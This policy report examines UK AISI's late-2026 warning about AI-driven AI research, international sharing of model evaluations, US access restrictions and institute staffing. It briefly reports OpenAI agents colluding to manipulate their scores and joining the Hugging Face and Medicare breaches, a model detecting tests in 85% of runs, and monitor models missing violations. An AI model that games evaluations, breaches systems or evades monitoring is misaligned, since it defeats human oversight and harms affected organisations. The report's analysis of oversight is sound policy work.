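On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham the institute's most prominent warning so far, a four-page letter about the growing risks from AI, in particular AI that does AI research. Software maintainers could not fix these risks. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it did so the next afternoon, the day he gave evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee.

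ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the company data in the letter. OpenAI said that its average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without help. Anthropic said that AI leads 26% of its research and development, with people only supervising, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI also placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, the first model to reach it.

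These figures show rapid change but don't measure progress. Six days of agent work may produce much less than six days of a researcher's work, and each company decides for itself what counts as "leading" a project. METR's estimate, which the letter also used, comes closer to measuring progress. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, later summarised it as showing that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

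The letter was less reassuring about supervision. Around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people reviewed roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That could be enough if the software reliably picks out the worst cases. In a UK AISI test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when monitoring another model, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning, perhaps because it accepted the explanations it found there. The test used an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's monitoring may do better or worse, but the result is a reason to doubt that access to a model's reasoning always makes supervision easier.

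The institute also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, despite the testers' attempts to disguise the tests. New models increasingly solve complex tasks without visible intermediate steps, which leaves less for a monitor to read. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

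The letter added that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and that around 700 of them then took part in the Hugging Face breach. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the breach, but OpenAI's own report said it had detected the unexpected behaviour. The two accounts may describe different moments, but the difference matters because OpenAI's version suggests that its monitoring worked.

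*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the length of cyber attack tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, almost a threefold increase in a year. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

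The central warning was that companies already rely heavily on their current models to build the next ones, often for months before a government tester sees those models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, explains the danger in general terms. Better AI can do more research, which can produce better AI, and dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone can measure them or develop safeguards. The primer also says the pace is uncertain and progress could slow.

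Some of the company data was already public. METR had released its estimate on 5 November, and OpenAI had reported on 18 November that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The letter's main contribution was to present evidence from several companies alongside the institute's own tests and give a prime minister an overall judgement. Publishing it within a day revealed little sensitive information, because the figures show how far automation has gone without explaining how to achieve it.

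### What followed the letter

Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must keep control of AI. The letter wasn't the only source of his concern, since he had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis the day before the letter's date. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled, added to the urgency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the government's measures, which include new funding and the steps below.

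| Measure | Position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | Creation announced |
| Review of all departments' cyber defences | Burnham had asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission it |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
| UK AISI's details of new international standards | Promised before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 24-hour reporting of serious attacks on essential services | Government promised to pass it |
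| "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Goal for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

Burnham wants the compact to include a principle that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluations. None of the measures requires a developer to tell the institute about a dangerous capability. The cyber bill would make essential services report attacks, which would help the NCSC see what attackers are doing but would not warn it of what an unreleased model can do.

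Members of Parliament have had less success getting the evidence behind such warnings. On 27 November, two days before the letter, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic about the passages removed from METR's report. White replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the full report because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company "continue to assess".

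## Sharing between countries

Much of the evidence in UK AISI's November letter concerned two American companies. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, but people in most of the world, including attackers, can use their models. A flaw in a common remote-access program is as dangerous to a hospital in Nairobi as to one in Ohio. AI agents can also reach foreign systems without anyone sending them there, as Australia learned from the Medicare breach.

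Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings because of the first Mythos model, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". Most of them could find out what the model could do only from Anthropic or someone Anthropic had given access.

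### Why governments hold information back

A government may withhold information from other countries for security, since it can't vet or discipline their staff. It may also want to use a capability secretly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A state that uses a model this way has reason to keep quiet about the flaws the model can find, because other countries might fix the ones the state relies on.

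Commercial competition also complicates sharing, because test results show how far ahead a company is and the government that receives them may be supporting a competitor. An institute that tested a model under an agreement with its developer would probably need the developer's consent to share the findings, even with a close ally.

Early access is also valuable in negotiations. At the G7, governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, and Chatham House expected the idea to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. A government that decides who counts as trusted can ask for concessions in return, including ones unrelated to AI.

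The European Union's experience with Mythos shows how quickly access can disappear. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access. Days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, including cyber defenders in allied countries and foreign employees of American companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA couldn't test. The EU waited three months even though it has much stronger legal powers over AI developers than Britain does.

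### The international network

Institutes and government offices from ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Testing "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify the plans in all four areas. The statement does not require members to warn each other of dangers, and it sets no deadline and no rules for handling secrets.

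The joint tests have mostly helped members learn to measure in the same way. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone could download it, so no member had to share confidential access. The testers found that small differences in method and hosting could change the model's score. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents.

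In December 2025 the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as the network's coordinator after a meeting in San Diego. The membership stayed the same. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the new focus as the science behind evaluation.

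The network finished its first best-practice guidance in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for independent evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose a test that fits the question, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep usable logs. Members plan to work next on other shared problems, especially testing agents.

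This kind of agreement helps countries interpret each other's test results. A model's hacking score can depend heavily on how many tokens the testers allow it, so a Japanese official who receives a British result needs to know that limit. But agreeing on a method doesn't give that official any information about what an unreleased model can do.

There is no public evidence that the network regularly exchanges confidential findings. In a paper linked to the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute recommended openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but "selective disclosure" of the most sensitive material, such as knowledge of jailbreaks and test data on weapons and hacking. That advice concerns what evaluators publish, so it doesn't rule out private exchanges. A working attack would be awkward to share among ten members with different alliances and no published secrecy rules, so any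 such sharing probably happens between pairs of members.

### Agreements between two countries

Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024, and late that year their institutes tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is the clearest public example of two institutes working on the same unreleased models. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. Both developers had agreed to this, so neither institute had to decide whether to share a company's secrets without permission.

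Three agreements followed in 2026. Australia and Canada signed the first on 5 March. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is between the two countries' industry departments and covers cooperation between their institutes.

Britain and Australia signed their memorandum of understanding on 25 May, while the Australian institute was still being set up. The department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says they aim to share "information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks", as well as good testing practice. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* also lists research findings, and Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks*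 reported that the agreement laid the groundwork for staff exchanges. The Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton also presented the agreement as support for the wider network.

The third, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), came on 13 October. It puts more emphasis on sharing information about frontier risks and capabilities. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, in which each institute could do part of the work.

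These agreements go further than the network's founding statement, because they name capability information as something to share. Australia, Britain and Canada also belong to the Five Eyes, so they already have ways to exchange secret intelligence. A British official could use these to send a classified finding to the Australian institute, although the recipient would still need a clearance.

A memorandum of understanding usually creates no legal duty, and an institute can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal 25 days after Britain and Australia signed one. The agreement could not have helped much, since OpenAI didn't document the breach until August. Staff exchanges may be the most useful part of such agreements, because someone who has worked in the other institute knows whom to call and how its tests work.

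### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 Britain temporarily lost early access to some of the American models that its institute depends on. Most of what is known comes from reports in the *Financial Times*, Politico and the *Telegraph*, and from what officials and companies later confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | What the press reported | What officials or companies confirmed |
|---|---|---|
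| 1 September | | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of US organisations" |
| By 9 September | *Financial Times*: UK AISI did not get the model before release, a first for a major model | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | Politico: the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them | An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day |
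| 11 October | *Telegraph*: the Trump administration reversed the request | Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies commented immediately |

Anthropic didn't explain why it had left out the British institute, but said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The *Financial Times* reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The government was milder in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, and added that "these risks do not stop at national borders".

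The request Politico reported came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment and the White House did not reply. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. UK AISI could still test the public versions, as any customer could, but it lost the time to test the models before release and perhaps the chance to test versions with fewer safeguards.

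It is unclear whether the White House was also behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) said that the administration had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico described a request, not an order, and reported it more than three weeks after Anthropic had restricted the model. The administration may well have made an earlier request, since the American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But UK AISI got GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American agencies had finished with Astra by then, or the policy had exceptions.

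The United States wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This was reasonable, since a new model might find flaws in the government's own networks. Britain loses little if the American review takes a week and the British one follows before release. The delay becomes a problem when the American review takes up all the time before release, or when nobody knows how long it will last.

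Keeping a model from British testers may not make American systems much safer. An institute can run many of its tests through an interface, without holding the weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the *Guardian* that AI companies' own security could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the companies' servers are a more serious weakness than an ally's test. In July, Chatham House argued that the earlier export controls, by shutting out foreign institutes, weakened the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis. The United States also gives up a second opinion from a better-funded institute. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

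Others saw the decision as part of a lasting change. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To a government with that view, a British-led network that relies on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Byrne doesn't speak for the administration, but his comment shows how easily access to a model can become tied to an unrelated dispute.

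The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded instead that safety testing should be compulsory. A British law could help with models that companies want to sell in Britain, but it would have been hard to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations.

The reversal came after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Butcher's summary of the *Telegraph* report, and covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described it as allowing developers to share models with Britain without getting into trouble with the administration, but not requiring them to. The best evidence that access returned is UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which began on 10 November, a week before the model's release. That test covers only OpenAI, and the October reports describe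 no written terms that would prevent another request.

The interruption is usually dated from the Politico report to the *Telegraph* report, a span of 17 days. Counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days, roughly a fifth to a third of the time open-weight models need to catch up on cyber abilities.

### What other countries can offer in return

Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the British government has only limited power over it. Most other members of the network have no frontier developer, so they need to offer something else to make sharing information with them worthwhile.

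Test methods are the easiest thing to offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that nonprofits around the world have adopted UK AISI's evaluation tools, and that Britain has often helped other countries set up similar institutes. For the Seoul meeting, Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of only the model inside it, and France's wrote about what to test first when time and access are short. Methods like these improve everyone's work, but they give a country little bargaining power because nobody needs to trade for a method once it has been published.

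Skilled testers are harder to replace. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. A developer that wants a hard test in the week before a launch has few alternatives. A small institute can't match that expertise, but it may know things that a large foreign one doesn't. Its staff can check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili, or whether an attack would work on equipment in the country's power stations. A country that has been attacked may also hold evidence that the developer lacks, such as the victim's server records.

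The third possible contribution is independence. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that arms control for AI, like nuclear disarmament, will fail without a way to check that countries keep their commitments, and that Australia could do the checking. An institute with no leading domestic AI company to protect has less reason to judge a model leniently or exaggerate a rival's faults. However, Australia is a close American ally, so China might not accept it as neutral. An Australian inspector would also need access to unreleased models, which only the developers and their governments can grant. Without it, the institute's staff would practise mainly on public models and have little experience with the ones they were supposed to judge.

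In November 2026 Britain offered other countries the expertise of its institute. This expertise could help a new institute avoid mistakes such as leaving a test connected to the open internet, and Britain can share it without asking the US government or a company. But Britain would often need the developer's agreement to share findings about a particular unreleased model.

### Incident alerts and China

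Governments may find it easier to share news of incidents than secret test results. A victim can learn from an alert which systems an agent has entered without learning how the developer trained it. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

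Because companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, a developer could in principle alert a foreign government directly, which the state and European reporting laws don't require. But the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could still wait weeks, as OpenAI did before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, but those reports reach other countries only if the US government shares them.

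China is not a member of the network and did not sign the Paris Call. It did sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and it could take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026 with a new scientific report on the state of AI. That forum can spread public evidence widely, but it is a poor place for a confidential warning because almost every government can attend.

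For now, Western institutes learn about Chinese models mainly by downloading the open-weight ones, which leaves out anything a Chinese company keeps for internal use. Chinese officials, likewise, can read only what UK AISI publishes. Neither side is likely to share its evaluation results with the other, because they would reveal its capabilities and the weaknesses in its defences.

A narrower channel seems more realistic. Chatham House lists emergency backchannels among the minimum arrangements that shared AI risks require, and it saw promising signs of future talks between governments despite US-China rivalry. If an American AI agent escaped its limits and began attacking Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials would need to learn quickly that the attack was an accident. The message would have to identify the agent's traffic and explain how to block it, but could leave out almost everything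 about the model.

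## Staff, computing and powers to act

A message about an escaped AI agent is useful only if the recipient reads it, believes it and can act on it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's message sat in a public inbox for about a day and a half, even though checking it didn't require a laboratory. Handling a finding about a new model's abilities requires far more from the recipient.

An institute needs five or six people to keep one phone desk staffed day and night. A week has 168 hours, and someone who works 37 hours a week for 44 weeks a year covers about 31 of them on average. Five or six people would be nearly half of the dozen or so staff CAISI had in autumn 2024. A rota of people on call at home is cheaper and probably good enough, provided developers have the phone number and whoever answers can reach a specialist quickly.

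The specialist then has to check the finding. For hacking tests, running the model is cheap. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy network cost about $2,000, whereas building the network took five months of skilled work. To reproduce a cyber result, an institute therefore needs a good test network and people who can read the transcripts more than it needs a supercomputer. It does need its own chips if it has to run a copy of the weights in a government building or train a model further to bring out a hidden ability.

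An institute needs security clearances and secure rooms in place before it receives an alarming result, because vetting can take months. Contacts at the cyber and health agencies also take time to build. An official who has worked with the evaluators will probably take a strange result seriously sooner than one who doesn't know them.

### What the three bodies have

The rows on computing and cleared facilities describe arrangements, not amounts.

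| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million for research and development in 2025/26; £60 million planned for 2026/27, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Comes out of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | About a dozen in autumn 2024 | More than 125 in 2025 by the Commission's count, including lawyers and policy staff |
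| Computing | Priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, promised in 2023 | Developers can host the models under test; the Energy Department, a partner, runs supercomputers | Can require developers to provide access to their models |
| Cleared facilities | Government vetting for staff; support from the National Cyber Security Centre | Agreements allow classified tests, with evaluators from other agencies | Commission rules for classified information; member states vet the staff |
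| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines and restrict sales |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which UK AISI belongs to, planned £60 million a year for the institute until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). Inflation would have reduced the real value of that sum while the number and difficulty of the tests grew. By July 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

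CAISI has far less. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money each year.

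The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in the Commerce Department along with CAISI, is much better funded. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for it, more than 40 times CAISI's current budget. Most of that money is not for testing AI, since the bureau polices exports of many technologies. But the department clearly has many more people to enforce restrictions on a model than to assess whether they are warranted.

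Developers operate on a larger scale still. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are offering a planned government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three years of UK AISI's planned budget, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

The companies also release models quickly. Between 1 September and 17 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least five: Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI took more than two years to evaluate about 30 models.

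### Britain's £500 million

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the October Budget had put "another £500 million" towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The statement did not include a breakdown of the money between the three.

The best available guide to how the £500 million is divided is the list HM Treasury published on 24 October. It includes an additional £120 million for UK AISI, which covers research and technical standards as well as testing. If this is part of the £500 million, at most 24% of the total goes to testing AI, and probably much less.

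Three other items on the list concern security: £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in British infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence with AI agents. Together with UK AISI's share, they come to £415 million. It isn't clear how this total relates to the £500 million, because the November statement mentions schools and councils but not biosecurity.

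The increase is still large for UK AISI. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, £120 million would add £40 million a year and raise its planned budget by two-thirds.

### Pay and recruitment

Institutes can't fill these posts with money alone, because people who can test a frontier model can also get jobs building one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing excellent technical staff into government even though it pays less than private companies. Early access to unreleased models and the chance to influence policy are probably part of the attraction. If so, a long interruption like the one in September would hurt recruitment as well as testing.

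The American bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but again withdrew his amendment, since nobody knew the right number. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the centre's head had resigned in July after three months, and such unstable leadership probably makes hiring harder too.

Institutes can also hire contractors. DSIT's tender notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, sought an outside partner for some of UK AISI's evaluation work. A contractor can pay market salaries and may start sooner than a new civil servant. But the institute has to vet the contractor's staff, and a firm that also does testing for AI developers may not want to upset them. Some of the institute's own staff need to understand each test well enough to defend its result to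 a minister.

### How many evaluators an institute needs

No institute has published a staffing formula, but a rough estimate is possible. It rests on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases a year | 24 | About the autumn 2026 pace of OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
| Risk areas tested for each model | 4 | Cyber attack; biology and chemistry; loss of control; strength of safeguards |
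| Work for each area | 12 staff weeks | Four people for three weeks, including set-up, reading transcripts and writing up; a guess |
| Repeat checks | 25% extra | One test in four needs a full repeat by a second team |
| Working weeks a year | 44 | Allows for holidays, illness and training |
| Share of time spent testing releases | Half | Staff also build new tests, do research and advise officials |

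The first round of tests takes 24 × 4 × 12 = 1,152 staff weeks a year, and repeat checks raise this to 1,440. Each evaluator has 22 weeks a year for this work, so it requires about 66 evaluators.

The number of evaluators an institute needs depends heavily on guesses about its workload. With 12 releases, three risk areas and eight staff weeks for each test, it needs 17. With 36 releases, five areas and 20 staff weeks, it needs 205. UK AISI could manage the middle case if most of its technical staff worked on evaluations, but not all of them do. A body with a dozen people couldn't manage even the lowest case.

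The 2024 American plan for a reporting office budgeted $8 million for 15 people, or about $530,000 each. At that rate, the 66 evaluators in the middle case would cost roughly $35 million a year. UK AISI's planned budget comes to at most £600,000 for each member of technical staff, including computing and research, and at that rate the evaluators would cost about £40 million. Both totals are well above the $20 million in the House bill and well below Obernolte's $100 million.

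An institute needs more testers in its busiest weeks than an annual average suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 22 September 2026. Under the same assumptions, testing one model from each company takes 96 staff weeks before any repeats. With three weeks of access, 32 people can do the work. With one week, the institute needs 96 people working on nothing else, which is almost UK AISI's entire technical staff. Access can be this short, since UK AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before its release. Two more weeks of early access could help an institute as much as tripling its test team, and developers could grant them at no cost to the taxpayer.

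AI agents may reduce the work by running tests and sorting transcripts, but they can't yet replace the people who check them. GPT-6.2 Astra missed many violations when it was used as a monitor. The estimate would be higher if it included models that companies use only internally, foreign open-weight models and emergencies.

### The possible responses

Once evaluators have a result they trust, responses can range from a private conversation with the developer to a ban. The institutes in Britain and the United States can use only the mildest of these.

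| Response | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice to the developer | CAISI, or the NSA for cyber abilities | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| Requested fix | CAISI can ask but not insist | UK AISI can ask but not insist | The Commission can ask, and fine a developer that doesn't comply |
| Delayed release | The developer decides; officials can ask | The developer decides; officials can ask | The Commission can hold a model back from the EU market |
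| Restricted access | The developer, or the Commerce Department through export controls | The developer | The Commission, within the EU market |
| Legal ban | Congress could pass one; export controls can have a similar effect | Parliament could pass one | The Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled |

Most findings should require only that the institute advise the developer and the developer fix the problem. A developer that learns its filters fail usually wants to repair them before its customers or the press find out. An institute needs stronger measures when the repair would delay a profitable launch or when the developer disputes the finding.

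The European powers come from the AI Act. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points to Articles 91 and 92, which cover requests for documents, evaluations of models and the use of independent experts. Article 93 covers remedies, up to the withdrawal of a model. The AI Office does the technical work, but the Commission formally makes the decisions. These powers apply only to the EU market, so the Commission couldn't stop a company in San Francisco from using a dangerous model internally or selling it in Brazil.

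Delaying or restricting a model mostly gains time, because open-weight models catch up within months and an order to one company does not cover a rival's model. Attackers can also do a lot with models already on sale. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A government that restricts a model should therefore decide beforehand what it wants defenders to do with that time.

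### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version of its top model meant for general use, on 9 June 2026. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company by letter to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The directive applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, so an export rule could govern who used the model in the company's offices.

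Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, Americans included. It said it had to do this to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). That is easy to believe, because an AI developer doesn't normally check its customers' nationality, and a single company account may serve employees of many nationalities.

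The official reasons remain unclear. According to RUSI, the government expressed concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, a category in American export law. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit, which Anthropic considered a narrow way around the safeguards. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls. These accounts are compatible if Anthropic knew which jailbreak had alarmed officials but never learned why they thought it justified cutting off every foreign user.

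Before the directive, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. In mid-June, around the G7 summit in France, President Trump said the company was no longer a threat to national security. RUSI reported that European leaders and AI companies did not discuss the directive at the summit. It also reported news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for assessing how severe a model's flaws are. If the framework was meant for cases like this one, the government acted on a flaw before it and Anthropic had worked out how to judge its severity.

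The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. It had first reviewed the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The department published no test result to justify starting or ending the controls. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI, which is part of the same department, had examined the jailbreak or whether anyone had asked it to. CAISI could not order or stop the withdrawal. That power belonged to the commerce secretary, who could use it without showing that a model had crossed any threshold.

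Export controls are also a poor fit for this kind of danger because they restrict users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to comply exactly, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a Canadian hospital's security team and any foreign engineers at Anthropic working on a repair would have lost access to the model. If the jailbreak gave attackers something new, 19 days was between about a tenth and a sixth of the time before open models would probably catch up.

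The government's one good argument was speed. Officials intervened three days after the launch, and no voluntary agreement could have stopped access that quickly against the company's wishes. If the jailbreak had let amateurs attack power stations, a crude order at that point would have been better than waiting until the third month for a well-designed one. There is too little public evidence to say whether the danger was close to that serious.

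### Testing and enforcement in one body

Putting testing and enforcement in one body, broadly as the EU has done, would make it harder to act without a technical basis, because officials deciding on a restriction would work alongside evaluators. In June, they could have asked those evaluators whether the jailbreak worked reliably and how much it added to what older models could already do. Warnings would also reach someone with authority sooner and with more detail, and a company could not ignore a requested fix without risking a fine.

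Enforcement powers can reduce an institute's access to developers' models and knowledge. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU AI Office because it is a regulator. The AI Office can compel developers to disclose a good deal, but it has to know what to ask for. A developer's engineer might informally mention an odd result or suggest a better way to elicit a capability. No legal request would have covered these, and she is less likely to share them if the listener may use them in a case against her employer.

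Enforcement powers would probably change the testing too. A decision to take a product off the market has to survive a challenge in court, so evaluators would have good reason to wait until they were sure, even though early warnings are most useful before then. A body that had restricted a model because of its own test would also find it awkward to admit later that the test was faulty, as tests of AI agents often are.

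For Britain and the United States, where access is voluntary, these costs seem too high for now. But the separation has to exist in practice. CAISI and the export-control bureau both answer to the commerce secretary, and RUSI observed that the June directive showed how "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A developer deciding what to tell CAISI in 2026 could reasonably ask how widely the information would be shared within the department.

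The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a workable model. It investigates plane crashes but can't ground aircraft. The transportation secretary must reply formally in writing to its safety recommendations within 90 days. The board therefore stays out of enforcement, but the department can't quietly ignore its findings. For AI, the reply would have to come within days, because 90 days could be most of the time before open models catch up. The arrangement would also need a rule for cases like June's, in which the enforcing agency acts first. The agency could act at once in an emergency, but would then have to give the institute its evidence and request a test within a week.

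## Mandate, independence and public accountability

Even with skilled testers and secure buildings, a safety institute could be the wrong body to hold dangerous information, because its officials might withhold a result that embarrasses a minister or understate one that would hurt a company they hope to work for later. Anyone who shares information with the institute or depends on its warnings needs some assurance that this won't happen.

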